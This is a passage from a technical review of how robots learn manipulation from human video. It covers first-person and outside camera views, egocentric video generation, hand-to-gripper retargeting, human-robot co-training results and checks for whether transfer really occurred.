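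Depth does not reveal surfaces the outside camera never saw. If a round cup 10 cm wide stands at (0, 0, 150), each camera sees a little less than half of its side, with no overlap. The person's thumb could be anywhere on the near side of the cup without changing the outside image. Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2023) give the same reason in *Ego-Exo4D* for why geometry alone cannot produce the first-person view. A model has to fill in hidden fingertips from what it has learned about hands and objects, and it may guess wrong.

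### Two collections of paired views

For Ego-Exo4D, 740 people in 13 cities wore camera glasses while four or five tripod cameras filmed them. The researchers synchronised the cameras to within one frame and located them all on a shared map. The 43 activities include cooking, bike repair, first aid, dance and football drills. The collection has 1,286 hours of video, counting each camera separately. Its 5,035 recordings average 2.6 minutes, so they cover about 220 hours of activity.

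Learning from an online video is harder for a robot, because the demonstration happened in another place and at another time. *EgoExoLearn* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recreated this situation with people. Participants watched outside-view demonstrations, then did the same task in one of four kitchens or three laboratories while wearing glasses that recorded their view and their gaze. They did five everyday tasks and three laboratory procedures. The collection has 96.5 hours of first-person video, averaging 13.4 minutes per video, and 23.5 hours of demonstrations, averaging 4.5 minutes. The demonstrations are shorter largely because most of them leave out repeated steps.

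### How well models relate the two views

In one Ego-Exo4D test, a model receives the outline of an object in one view and has to find the object in the other, without being given the camera positions. Predictions are scored by overlap, which is the area inside both the predicted and true outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them. The best baseline reached 35% when the given outline came from the worn camera and 27% when it came from an outside camera. These figures are from the paper's results table, but its text gives lower ones, below 24%.

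Predicting where an object would appear in a first-person view that the model never receives was harder still. A baseline without the worn camera's position reached an overlap of 5%, and one that had it reached 10%. Both figures ignore errors in location, because the researchers first moved each predicted outline onto the object's true centre. The baselines were different kinds of network, so the gap does not isolate the value of knowing the camera's position, though knowing it clearly did not solve the problem.

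Adding outside video to the training data can reduce accuracy. When Grauman and colleagues trained a standard video network to recognise 278 steps of various tasks in first-person clips, its accuracy was 35.9% with first-person training video alone and 31.0% with outside video added. Outside video did help a network that first learned to match synchronised clips from the two views, which reached 41.5%.

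EgoExoLearn's results suggest that the wearer's gaze can provide part of that connection. In one test, a model has to pick which of 20 outside clips shows the same action as a first-person clip, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. A model trained on both views was right 49% of the time, and 55% when it also used a crop of the first-person video around the point of gaze. Magnification does not explain the gain, because for a model trained only on first-person video, cropping around the gaze raised accuracy from 40% to 46%, while cropping around the centre of the picture lowered it to 25%.

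The effect was larger when a model trained on first-person video predicted which objects the next action in an outside video would involve. The right object was among its five best guesses 18% of the time, averaged over object types. Training on gaze-centred crops raised this to 38%.

### Aligning videos of different people in different places

Online videos have no gaze recordings, but a detector that finds hands and the objects they touch can pick out much the same regions as gaze would. *Learning Fine-grained View-Invariant Representations from Unpaired Ego-Exo Videos via Temporal Alignment* (Xue and Grauman, 2023) builds its method, AE2, around such a detector. AE2 needs only first-person and outside videos of the same action, which can come from different people and places, whereas the time-contrastive network that learned from two phones needed synchronised recordings.

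1. In each frame, the detector picks out two hand regions and two object regions. A network computes features for these regions and for the whole image, and combines them into an embedding of 128 numbers.
2. Dynamic time warping lines up two videos. If $c_{i,j}$ is the cost of matching frame $i$ of one video to frame $j$ of the other, the cheapest alignment up to that pair costs

$$C(i,j)=c_{i,j}+\min\{C(i-1,j-1),\;C(i-1,j),\;C(i,j-1)\}$$

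3. The program plays one video backwards and aligns the pair again. If $A$ is the cost of the normal alignment and $A_{\text{rev}}$ the cost of the reversed one, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}=A+\lambda\max\{0,\;A-A_{\text{rev}}\}$$

The second term penalises the network when the reversed video fits better than the original. The cycle-consistency loss has no such penalty. Reversing the frames also worked better than shuffling them, because many frames of a slow action look alike and a shuffled video can still seem to be in order. Reversal doesn't help with an action that looks the same in both directions.

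The researchers tested whether the embedding carried over between views by training a classifier to recognise the phase of an action in outside frames, then using it on first-person frames. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which account for both missed and false detections.

| Action | Training videos | Cycle consistency | Cycle consistency with an order term | AE2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking eggs | 118 | 52 | 58 | 72 |
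| Pouring milk | 77 | 81 | 82 | 83 |
| Pouring liquid | 137 | 43 | 60 | 66 |
| Tennis forehand | 173 | 33 | 82 | 86 |

On the egg videos, a time-contrastive network scored 57 even though it used synchronised pairs, which AE2 ignored. The gain on the milk videos was small, perhaps because they came from a controlled setting with fixed outside cameras. The pouring-liquid videos came from unrelated public collections, and Xue and Grauman found failures there in matching frames and synchronising videos.

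AE2 was not tested on a robot. An embedding like this could support a progress reward because it indicates the stage of the task in either view. But it does not show where the fingers were on the egg, which a policy that copies actions would need.

### Generating the first-person view

Another approach is to generate the missing first-person video. Early systems, described in the survey *Bridging Perspectives* (2025), trained a generator against a classifier. *EgoX* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts a large pretrained video generator and needs only one outside video. It also gives the generator a rough first-person rendering based on the scene's geometry. Speed is no longer a serious obstacle, since *StreamEgo* (2026) generates 24.3 frames per second on a single H100 processor.

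For imitation, the hands and objects also have to be in the right place. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this for one system in *VBot Exo2Ego Policy*.

1. Two phones with depth sensors record the same task, one worn and one fixed. Both start by filming the same part of the scene, because views from opposite sides may have too little in common for software to work out how the cameras relate.
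2. A vision-language model describes the actor's movements in order. If several people are in the video, a screenshot can show which one to follow.
3. A pretrained video generator learns to produce the first-person video from the outside video and the description. For most of training, it also receives the worn camera's lines of sight on half the clips. The researchers phase these out before the last fifth of training, so the finished system needs no camera measurements.
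4. Additional training losses penalise misplaced hands and objects.

On 546 test clips, the system did better than EgoX on all five measures of image quality, but it often put hands and objects in the wrong place. When trained with the image loss alone, it placed 12% of hand landmarks within 5% of the image width of their position in the real first-person video. Adding a loss on hand position raised this to 20%, though the figure was only 11% in unfamiliar settings. In a separate version, a loss on hand and object regions raised the average overlap between generated and real objects from 5% to 8%.

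Some of the hand error may come from the network that located the landmarks in both the real and the generated videos. But a policy trained on hand positions from the generated videos would often learn to reach for the wrong place. Rao and colleagues evaluated the videos but not a policy trained on them. Until someone tests such a policy, generated first-person video seems better suited to teaching what usually happens in a task than to supplying exact actions.

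*WorldWander* (2025) translates video between outside and first-person views in both directions, so in principle a robot could convert its own images to match an outside demonstration, rather than converting the demonstration. The robot would still have to invent the parts of the scene that its camera doesn't capture.

### Accounting for the camera's position

A designer can also keep the original images and give the policy the camera's position. In the example with two cameras, the pen tip was right of centre in one image and left of centre in the other. A policy trained on both images without knowing which camera took them would have to link opposite sides of the picture to the same movement. One solution is to attach a line of sight to each part of the image. Rao and colleagues use this format for their video generator:

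$$r=(o\times d,\;d)$$

Here $o$ is the camera's position and $d$ is the viewing direction for that part of the image. The cross product $o\times d$ is the same whichever point on the line is used as $o$, so these six numbers identify a line in space regardless of the camera. In the later part of training, the generator's loss was about 8% lower than in an earlier run without this input. This result is about generating video and does not show that a robot would act better.

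Training on synthesised viewpoints is meant to make the policy work wherever the camera is placed. A program reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, renders it from many positions, and pairs every rendering with the same robot action. The method is most reliable for small changes in angle. Rao and colleagues note that images projected into a new view can have holes, distorted surfaces and objects that wrongly hide one another. Moving the view from a tripod to the actor's head exposes many surfaces the original camera did not capture.

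Both techniques therefore suit a robot whose camera has moved by a moderate amount. Neither can locate the thumb behind the cup.

### Choosing where to watch from

A learner that can choose its viewpoint may be able to avoid some of these gaps. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein, Singla and Weinberger, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot watching someone chop vegetables. The side view shows how the knife moves, and the front view shows where the fingers are. The robot picks one view for each demonstration and has to combine what it learns from the different views.

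They proved when this is enough for a simple kind of reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the scene, and view $v$ shows the features multiplied by a matrix $A_v$. If the matrices, stacked vertically, have rank $d$, the views together determine every feature. A learner that matches the demonstrator's average features in every view then earns the same reward as the demonstrator.

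This guarantee fails when the reward depends on a combination of features. Suppose a robot has to fill a cup from a tap. One camera shows only whether the cup is in place, and the other shows only whether the tap is running.

| | Half the time | The other half | How often the cup fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Cup in place, tap running | No cup, tap off | Half the time |
| Learner | Cup in place, tap off | No cup, tap running | Never |

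For both agents, one camera shows a cup half the time and the other shows running water half the time, so watching more demonstrations through one camera at a time will never reveal the difference between the agents. A view of both the cup and the tap would reveal it immediately, as would synchronised recordings from the two cameras. A designer should therefore list the conditions that have to hold at the same time and choose a view that shows them together.

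Klein and colleagues also tested ways for a learner to choose views itself. In 100 simulated grid worlds, where the learner knew how its actions worked, active choice beat random choice for the first two-thirds of the demonstrations. Results were mixed when the learner had to work from images. One strategy favoured views in which a classifier could easily distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, with a bonus for rarely used views. When six of the eight views were useless, the best version of this strategy still picked a useless one 61% of the time, compared with 75% for random choice.

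Another strategy favoured views that differed from the rest. On a simulated arm, it did best when one view was informative and five were blank, but worst when most views were informative, probably because the blank view was then the unusual one. No strategy did best in every test, so for a fixed workspace, having a person choose the view is probably safer.

### Having the demonstrator wear the camera

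For new recordings, the simplest solution is often to have the demonstrator wear the camera. The video then shows the hands and objects at close range, as a robot's head camera would. Some teams put cameras on the demonstrator's wrists instead, to match a robot's wrist cameras. Differences in eye height, head movement and hands remain, but the designer no longer has to generate a new view from outside video.

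The main drawback of using only first-person demonstrations is that existing video filmed from outside goes unused. Burnwal and colleagues also note that first-person demonstrations can be difficult or impossible to collect.

A worn camera also misses most of the wearer's body, which matters if a humanoid has to learn how to step, lean or crouch. *ExoActor* (2026) controls humanoids using an outside view of the whole body, its surroundings and the relevant objects. This requires external cameras, which may not be available where the robot works. The paper suggests that future models could generate the outside view from the robot's own cameras.

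If whole-body movement matters, a designer can add a synchronised tripod camera to the worn one, and can also use the paired recordings to test any system that converts one view into the other. If only outside video exists, the robot can use it mostly to learn the order of the steps and how the objects should move. A few demonstrations from the robot's own viewpoint can then supply the details of the grasp.

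## Training one model on human and robot motion together

When a demonstrator wears a camera and software tracks their hands, the recording, like a robot's, pairs images from about head height with the path of the hand or gripper. Several teams therefore treat the person as another robot and train a single policy on both sets of recordings.

The policy usually learns by behavioural cloning. With $\mathcal{H}$ for the human recordings, $\mathcal{R}$ for the robot's, and $\ell$ for the error in the predicted motion, training looks for

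$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{H}\cup\mathcal{R}}\big[\ell(\pi(o),a)\big]$$

This formula has no reward, so it doesn't separate what people wanted to achieve from what was merely convenient to do with hands. Suppose the human recordings show a person scooping up five pens at once, and the robot recordings show the robot moving them in five trips. If the policy's features distinguish the hand from the gripper, the policy can learn to scoop with a hand and make separate trips with a gripper, and the human recordings add little. If the features don't distinguish them at all, the policy may attempt the scoop with the gripper.

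### Turning hand motion into robot motion

Retargeting puts both bodies' motion into one format, usually the position and orientation (together, the pose) of the robot's end-effector, the gripper or hand at the end of its arm. The wearer's head complicates this because it moves. Kareer, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *EgoMimic*, recorded people with camera glasses, which measure each hand pose relative to wherever the head is at that moment. To label the image taken at time $t$, their program converts every later pose to the camera's position at time $t$:

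$$a_i=T_t^{-1}\,T_i\,p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the hand's pose relative to the camera at time $i$, and $T_i$ is the camera's pose in the room. Suppose a hand starts 30 cm in front of the camera and reaches 20 cm forward while the wearer leans 10 cm forward. The hand ends 40 cm from the camera, so relative to the camera it has moved only 10 cm. The formula adds the 10 cm lean to recover the true reach of 20 cm.

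This conversion leaves head movement out of the action. But *ActiveScale* (2026) points out that people move their heads to find objects and see past obstructions. Some robots now learn to do the same.

The designer also has to choose which part of the hand stands for the gripper. Phantom used the midpoint between two fingertips. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *EasyMimic*, object that fingertips shift relative to each other during fine work, and that the wrist is too far from the object. They use the midpoint between a thumb joint and the base of the index finger, and take the orientation from a plane through five points on those two fingers. The distance $d$ between the two fingertips sets the gripper's opening:

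$$g=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{d-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

If 2 cm counts as closed and 10 cm as open, a gap of 6 cm gives an opening of 0.5. The program labels actions from these poses in the same way as Phantom does.

Other systems copy the path of the hand but not its grip. Kareer later led a larger study at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). The team thought it too hard to estimate how open a hand is while it handles an object, so their policy learns gripper commands from robot data alone. Each human action has six numbers for each hand's change in pose and six for the head's motion, which stands in for the movement of the robot's base. The team also labelled the videos with written sub-tasks, such as picking up a spice bottle, and trained the model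 to predict them.

On the company's own test recordings, the hand tracker misplaced joints by 29 mm on average, but by only 8 mm once the predicted hand was aligned with the real one, so most of the error was in the placement of the whole hand. The actions describe movement relative to the current pose, so an error in position cancels out if it stays constant during a reach, but not if it changes. For example, if every pose in a reach is 3 cm too far away, the length of the reach is still right.

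### From matched hardware to matched features

EgoMimic reduced the differences between the human and robot data before training. Its robot had two lightweight arms hung from a torso like a person's, and it wore the same model of glasses as the human demonstrators, at about eye height. EgoMimic also applied the red-line edit that Phantom's designers later tested to both the human and robot images.

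They also normalised each source separately, subtracting its average from every pose and action and dividing by its standard deviation. If the hands' positions have a standard deviation of 10 cm and the grippers' 5 cm, a normalised value of 1 means 10 cm from the average for a person and 5 cm for the robot. This correspondence is crude and could match the wrong positions if the two sets of recordings show different tasks.

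A shared network then predicted hand poses on human data, and both gripper poses and joint commands on robot data. Only the joint commands drove the robot, because its six-jointed arms often could not follow a path of gripper poses smoothly. The human data influenced those commands only through the shared part of the network.

Adding the human data improved performance on three long tasks by 34% to 228% compared with using robot data alone. An extra hour of hand recordings also improved performance more than an extra hour of robot recordings. The robot's resemblance to a person may have contributed to these gains, so they may not carry over to an arm bolted to a table.

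Much of the same group then found that co-training often left human and robot examples in separate clusters of features. *EgoBridge* adds a loss that pulls matching examples together. Let $D_{ij}$ be the squared distance between the features of human example $i$ and robot example $j$. For each robot example, dynamic time warping finds the human example with the most similar motion, and the program multiplies the distance for that pair by a small number $\lambda$ to get the cost $\tilde C_{ij}$. Other pairs keep their full distance. The total loss is

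$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}}+\alpha\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\tilde C_{ij}$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight and the transport plan $T$ matches the whole batch of human examples to the whole batch of robot examples at close to the lowest total cost.

Suppose the features are single numbers. For the human, a reach to the left is at 0 and a reach to the right is at 1. For the robot, a reach to the left is at 3 and a reach to the right is at 2. By squared feature distance alone, the correct matching totals 9 + 1 = 10 and the crossed one totals 4 + 4 = 8, so the program would pull opposite movements together. With $\lambda=0.1$, the correct matching totals 1, which is lower than the crossed one's total.

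With this loss, the robot could handle objects, scenes and tasks that appeared only in the human data. The policies co-trained without it failed entirely in these cases.

### Testing what only people had shown

The Physical Intelligence study used none of these alignment losses or image edits. It started from π0.5, a VLA that the company had pretrained on many robots and tasks. People wore a camera on the head and, in some tests, one on each wrist. They recorded 3 hours of video for each of three tasks and 5 hours for the fourth, or roughly 200 to 600 demonstrations per task. The researchers mixed each task's human data in equal parts with robot data from the most similar task and fine-tuned the model on the mixture.

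Each test required something that the robot data did not contain.

| Task | Robot data | What only people showed | Robot data alone | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put spice bottles on a rack | Other homes | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | Other homes | The bedroom used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | Rubbish and dinnerware | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
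| Sort eggs | Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, the third gives the share of objects put in the right place, and the last gives sorting accuracy. The 57% for eggs is close to chance because a robot trained without examples of sorting put eggs in either carton. With human data, the robot also placed four more eggs correctly on average. The later version of the paper adds a task, sorting tools into a box and latching its lids, in which human data raised the progress score by 59 percentage points.

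Kareer and colleagues ran 20 to 40 trials per experiment, so the gain on the dresser is only about twice its standard error. The gain on the spice rack is harder to attribute to chance.

They also recorded why attempts failed. A reasoning failure means the robot tried the wrong step or chose the wrong place, and a dexterity failure means it tried the right thing but fumbled.

| Task | Reasoning failures, without and with human data | Dexterity failures, without and with human data |
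|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | 39%, 6% | 29%, 23% |
| Dresser | 62%, 23% | 12%, 26% |
| Table | 39%, 13% | 61%, 65% |
| Eggs | 52%, 50% | 43%, 15% |

Except in the egg task, the robot mostly learned from people what to do rather than how to do it. It may have fumbled more at the dresser only because more attempts got far enough to fumble. Still, one would expect this pattern from training data with no grip commands, and Kareer and colleagues list transferring dexterity as an open problem.

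The human data nevertheless helped with movement as well as the choice of steps. On the spice rack and dresser tasks, one part of the model names the next sub-task and another produces the movement. Giving human data to only one part worked less well than giving it to both. When only the sub-task predictor had it, the robot might respond to "pick up the spice bottle" by taking one that was already on the tray. When only the movement part had it, the predictor kept giving the instruction to pick up a bottle long after the robot had done so.

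The wrist cameras improved results on the dresser and the table but made no clear difference on the other two tasks. The researchers placed them on the palm side, where the back of the hand does not hide the object.

### Varying the pretraining

To find out why such a simple recipe worked, the team repeated the experiment with six starting models. One was a vision-language model with no robot training. Four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, using only data from the two kinds of robot in the tests. The last had trained on the full mixture, which added data from many other robots. The team fine-tuned two copies of each model, one with human data and one without.

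Human data gave no benefit at 0% or 25%. On the dresser, it began to help only above 50%, and may have done some harm before that. The gains were large at 75% and 100%, and larger when the mixture included other robots.

On the egg task, accuracy levelled off as pretraining grew if the model had no human data, but kept rising if the same set of human recordings was added. This suggests that a better starting model gains more from human data, and is not simply better at everything. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) compares this growing benefit to abilities that appear in language models only above a certain scale. The sweep does not separate variety from quantity, because a model that trained on more combinations of scene and task also trained on more data. Six starting points are also too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady increase.

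The team then plotted the models' features in two dimensions. Without pretraining, human and robot examples formed separate groups, which overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse. This fits the idea that varied robot experience teaches a model to represent a task independently of the body doing it. But overlap in a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence that the full features no longer distinguish humans from robots. Cai and colleagues' probe, for example, could identify human and robot examples perfectly from a co-trained model's features. Overlap and transfer also increased together, but the plot doesn't show that one caused the other.

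### What human data is worth compared with robot data

For the eggs and the dresser, human data was nearly as useful as a comparable amount of data from the target robot doing the same task. It was much less useful for the table, where the paper reports 25% with human data alone and 65% with the target robot's data. The 25% is lower than the 63% in the main test, presumably because the main test's policy also had robot data.

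The researchers also collected 7.45 hours of table clearing on a UR5, a different model of robot arm. Transfer from the UR5, like transfer from people, beat the baseline but did not match data from the target robot. This supports treating a person as another robot, at least on this task, though the UR5 recordings were more than twice as long as the human ones.

### Systems that still align the two sources

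In *ACE-Ego-0*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 1,479 hours of human video from six public collections and 4,535 hours of robot and simulated data. They expressed all motion relative to the head camera and made three further adjustments.

- A code computed from the robot's joint layout tells the part of the model that produces actions which body it is controlling. Human recordings get a learned code instead.
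- Each prediction covers two seconds, which is 20 steps for a robot recorded at 10 steps per second and 60 for one recorded at 30. This corrects for different recording rates, but not for people working faster than robots.
- Human labels count only as far as the researchers trust them. Wrist position has a weight of 1, while wrist rotation and grip have a weight of 0.001. Sudden jumps in the tracked hand lower the weight further.

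The table gives average success on 24 simulated tasks for a humanoid, with 50 trials per task.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.8% |
| Without equal prediction times | 71.7% |
| Without body codes | 70.9% |
| Human labels weighted like robot labels | 69.2% |
| Robot data only | 68.3% |
| No robot or human pretraining | 65.4% |

Human video added 4.5 points with the weights and only 0.9 without them. With 1,200 trials per version, differences of one or two points could be due to chance, so the weighting is the only adjustment with reasonably clear support. On a real two-armed robot, the system averaged 78.3% over six tasks, compared with 71.7% for a fine-tuned π0.5. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to the human data.

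A smaller, more direct test used the real robot. After fine-tuning on 34 robot demonstrations of sweeping cubes into a dustpan, the policy succeeded in one of 10 trials. Adding 419 human recordings raised this to four of 10. The human hands had covered nearly five times as much of the workspace as the robot's gripper, which may explain the gain, though three extra successes are not much evidence.

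Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LIDEA*, align the policy's visual inputs across human and robot demonstrations. They first draw robots over people in video to make nearly 5 million pairs of matching images. With these pairs, they train an encoder to give the drawn robot the same features that another network gives the original hand. They then train the encoder to give the real robot those features too. For depth data, they delete the points belonging to the hand or robot arm and insert the same virtual gripper in both the human and robot data. The policy never trains on the edited images.

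With 20 robot and 72 human demonstrations of stacking, this policy completed the task in 80% of trials. Its success rate fell to 20% without the feature training and to 40% without the changes to the depth data. Using the robot demonstrations alone gave 50%, so adding unaligned human data lowered the success rate. On the first stage of a bread-making task, 8 robot and 48 human demonstrations gave 80% success, compared with 33% when the policy trained on edited video instead.

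Generalisation was weaker. Xu and colleagues tested towel folding with a pink towel that appeared only in the human data, and placed a blue one nearby as a distraction. Human data raised the success rate for grasping the first corner from 36% to 63%, but for complete folds only from 18% to 27%. The rates for complete folds would fit two and three successes in 11 trials.

EasyMimic runs on an arm and cameras that cost less than $300 in total. For each of four tasks, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 human videos and 20 robot demonstrations. They painted the hand in random colours in the videos so that the model could not rely on skin, and gave the model separate input and output layers for human and robot movements. Adding the human videos to the 20 robot demonstrations raised the average score, which includes partial credit for each stage, from 0.51 to 0.88. Training on the human data first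 and the robot data afterwards scored 0.75 and took about 1.6 times as long as training on both together. EgoVLA also trains on human data first, and Zamani and Ziaeetabar describe it as part of a trend towards learning mainly from people and using a small amount of robot data to adapt.

The full system averaged 0.87 on three of the tasks. Removing the conversion of hand motion reduced the average to 0.60, sharing the output layers reduced it to 0.47, and leaving the hand unpainted reduced it to 0.40. Painting only the thumb and index finger gave the lowest average, 0.27. Each score comes from ten trials per task.

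### Does enough pretraining make alignment unnecessary?

EasyMimic also supplies a direct test of how pretraining and human data interact. When the part of the model that produces actions started from random values, human data raised the score from 0.15 to 0.53. When that part was pretrained, human data raised it from 0.25 to 0.87. Pretraining on robots therefore increased the benefit, as Physical Intelligence found, but the benefit did not depend on it once the two sources were aligned. (The vision and language part was pretrained in both cases.)

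LIDEA fits the same explanation, because its policy is not a large pretrained VLA and has few robot demonstrations to teach it what human and robot bodies have in common. ACE-Ego-0 is harder to explain this way. It trained on thousands of hours of robot data, yet human labels added almost nothing until the researchers weighted them. Label quality may be the reason. Physical Intelligence asked people to repeat chosen tasks with their hands in view, and reviewers rejected about a tenth of the recordings. ACE-Ego-0 instead estimates hand motion from public video that mostly shows other tasks.

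Physical Intelligence's recipe also aligns human and robot data more than its description suggests. The hand and gripper share an action format, the human's wrist cameras mimic the robot's, and written sub-tasks link the recordings. According to *EgoWAM* (2026), co-training without such alignment can teach the robot movements it cannot make and lower its performance. *EgoWAM* instead trains the model to predict how the scene will change as well as how each body should act. This transferred more consistently from everyday human video than copying actions did.

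The pretraining sweep shows that plain co-training can work with a strong enough starting model. The researchers never added an alignment loss to their best model, so the sweep doesn't show whether one would help. AdvDex, which starts from a pretrained VLA, did worse without its alignment loss. A fairer test would train the full π0.5 on the same human recordings with and without EgoBridge's loss.

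For now, a team with a widely pretrained model and carefully recorded video can reasonably start with plain co-training. A team with a small policy should align both images and actions from the start. If the hand motion comes from video that wasn't recorded for robot training, ACE-Ego-0's results support trusting position far more than rotation or grip. *EgoStudy* (2026) examines these three parts of the motion separately. The robot's own demonstrations still have to cover every kind of grasp the task needs.

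## Testing whether the task carried over and which gaps remain

A gripper that puts five pens in a cup after co-training on human video may have learned nothing from the person. Its own demonstrations, its pretraining, or an engineer's adjustments before the test may have been enough. Five checks help rule out these explanations and catch some other common mistakes.

1. Train the same policy without the demonstrator's data and keep everything else. If the gripper fills the cup just as often, the human video did not help, however good the result looks.
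2. Train the policy on demonstrations from the learner's own body instead. This gives an approximate upper bound. Without it, 50% success might look like poor transfer, even if the gripper would reach only 55% with its own data.
3. Withhold something from training. It can be a whole body, as in the X-MAGICAL tests, or an object or step that only the demonstrator's data contains, as in the Physical Intelligence study. Otherwise, a policy that repeats what the robot practised can pass for one that learned from the person.
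4. If the method learns a reward, use it to score failed runs. This guards against mistaking a rising reward for completed tasks.
5. Record the work that people did on the new robot. Otherwise, a high success rate can make a system look autonomous when engineers supplied much of the performance.

Mattson and colleagues' results showed that an average over all runs is not enough to test the reward. Suppose four runs succeed and six fail, giving 24 pairs of one success and one failure. If the reward ranks one failure above every success but orders the other pairs correctly, it gets 20 of the 24 pairs right. Reinforcement learning would still steer the gripper towards that failure.

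### More human video, the same robot data

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of human data rather than just comparing training with and without it. Models were trained with the same robot data and 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of a collection of first-person human video. The full collection was 1,848 hours, filtered from about 18,000. The robot data came from a real two-armed robot (273 hours) and a simulated one (81 hours).

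Human video supplied three-quarters of the training examples at every scale, so the 1% model trained repeatedly on the same 18 hours. The experiment therefore measures the value of more varied human video, not of more training on it.

The researchers compared a VLA with a world-action model (WAM), which predicts how the video will continue as well as what the robot should do. Both models predict the wrist and fingertips separately. With $p_w$ and $p_f$ for the positions of the wrist and a fingertip, $R_w$ for the wrist's orientation and $R_c$ for the camera's orientation at the start, the two position targets are

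$$\Delta p_w(t)=R_c^{\top}\big(p_w(t)-p_w(0)\big),\qquad p_{f|w}(t)=R_w(t)^{\top}\big(p_f(t)-p_w(t)\big)$$

If a hand moves 10 cm without turning or bending its fingers, the first target changes by 10 cm and the second stays the same. A model can therefore get better at moving the hand without getting better at using the fingers, which is roughly what happened.

| Change from 1% to 100% of the human video | VLA | WAM |
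|---|---|---|
| Wrist-translation error, real-robot recordings | Down 20.2% | Down 18.8% |
| Wrist-translation error, simulated recordings | Down 14.6% | Down 9.6% |
| Wrist-rotation and fingertip errors | No consistent decline | No consistent decline |
| Task success in simulation | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |

These are squared errors, so a 20% fall means the typical distance from the correct position fell by about 11%, a modest improvement for a hundredfold increase in human video.

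The gains in task success are less certain. After further training on simulated robot data, each policy had 240 trials, so the increases amount to 13 and 14 extra successes. Either increase could be due to chance, though success rose for both models as their prediction errors fell. Yuan and colleagues did not run the policies on the real robot, so the result for real-robot data is only about prediction.

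The researchers suggest that hand tracking is too inaccurate to capture small changes in wrist angle and finger position. During contact, a small error can also change which part of a finger touches the object, and a robot hand may need a different adjustment from a human one to keep hold of it. The study did not test these explanations against each other. Better sensors would help if tracking is the main problem, but if the main problem is contact, a gap would remain even with perfect tracking.

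Errors were also lower when each clip showed a complete action and had a detailed caption. Training on video from a single public collection gave errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as training on a similar amount of mixed video, but robot supervision also differed between the two conditions.

As the amount of human video increased, the VLA's features for human and robot images moved closer together. The WAM's features showed no consistent change, but its wrist error also fell. Transfer therefore does not require the overlapping features that Kareer and colleagues saw in their co-trained models.

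### The same kitchen, a less similar demonstrator

Yuan and colleagues varied the amount of human data but not how differently the people and robots worked. Kedia and colleagues varied that difference across three levels in simulation, with a robot arm that always did its kitchen tasks one at a time. At the easy level, the demonstrator moved as the robot did but looked like a sphere. At the medium level, it also handled objects differently, for example by lifting something that the robot dragged. At the hard level, which is the test described earlier, the demonstrator did two tasks at once.

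Their method, RHyME, creates the paired examples that its training data lack.

1. An encoder learns features from unpaired videos of the demonstrator and the robot.
2. The program cuts each robot video into clips, finds the most similar clip of the demonstrator for each, and joins these into an artificial demonstration.
3. The policy learns to predict the robot's recorded actions from either the robot's own video or the artificial demonstration.

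The robot can then follow a new video of the demonstrator. The distance between two clips is the lowest total cost of matching their frames:

$$d=\min_M\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}M_{ij}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the difference between frame $i$ of one clip and frame $j$ of the other, and $M_{ij}$ is how much of frame $i$ the program matches to frame $j$. All frames in a clip have equal weight.

Suppose a robot spends half a clip moving a kettle, with the embedding (1, 0), and half switching on a light, with the embedding (0, 1). A demonstrator who does both at once might have the embedding (0.71, 0.71) throughout. The difference between two frames is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so the demonstrator's clip is at distance 0.29 from the robot's. A clip showing only the kettle is at distance 0.5 from the robot's, so the program correctly chooses the clip with both tasks. Cycle consistency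 is less reliable here, because matching a kettle frame to a demonstrator frame and back could just as easily end at a light frame.

The table shows the share of demonstrated tasks that the robot completed. The figure in brackets is how often it attempted tasks that the video did not show. XSkill is an earlier method that trains its policy on robot videos alone and relies on shared features to imitate a demonstrator with a different body.

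| Mismatch | XSkill | RHyME with cycle consistency | RHyME with optimal transport | Correct pairs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82% (5%) | 75% (5%) | 96% (5%) | 92% (7%) |
| Medium | 40% (2%) | 57% (51%) | 72% (4%) | 92% (0%) |
| Hard | 1% (53%) | 34% (65%) | 53% (28%) | 92% (1%) |

The last column is a useful upper bound. With the right pairs, the robot did as well at the hard level as at the easy one, so the demonstrations contained what it needed and its body could do the tasks. Kedia and colleagues' method therefore did worse at the hard level because it had trouble finding the right pairs.

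RHyME and XSkill were also tested on a real robot arm with videos of a human hand. On ten videos that each showed a new combination of three familiar tasks, RHyME completed 67% of the 30 tasks and XSkill 33%. RHyME's lead was ten tasks, and nine of those were switching on the light, which XSkill never tried to do. On familiar combinations, the two methods were close, with RHyME at 58% and XSkill at 52%.

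Even the new combinations of tasks relied on transitions already in the robot's own data. RHyME cannot learn a sequence if the robot has never made the transitions between its tasks.

### The same bodies, a less similar scene

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, kept the difference between bodies roughly fixed and changed the robot's surroundings. For example, a person might make tea by steeping a tea bag, while the robot's tea bag is in a different place or missing.

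The table gives success rates on a real two-armed robot, judged by people. The policies had trained on paired human and robot recordings of other tasks, then on ten robot demonstrations of each new task. The test tasks, such as pouring and placing objects, were simpler than making tea.

| Level | What the robot finds | Average of four policies | XSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The same tea bag in the same place | 42% | 53% |
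| L1 | The same tea bag somewhere else | 42% | 57% |
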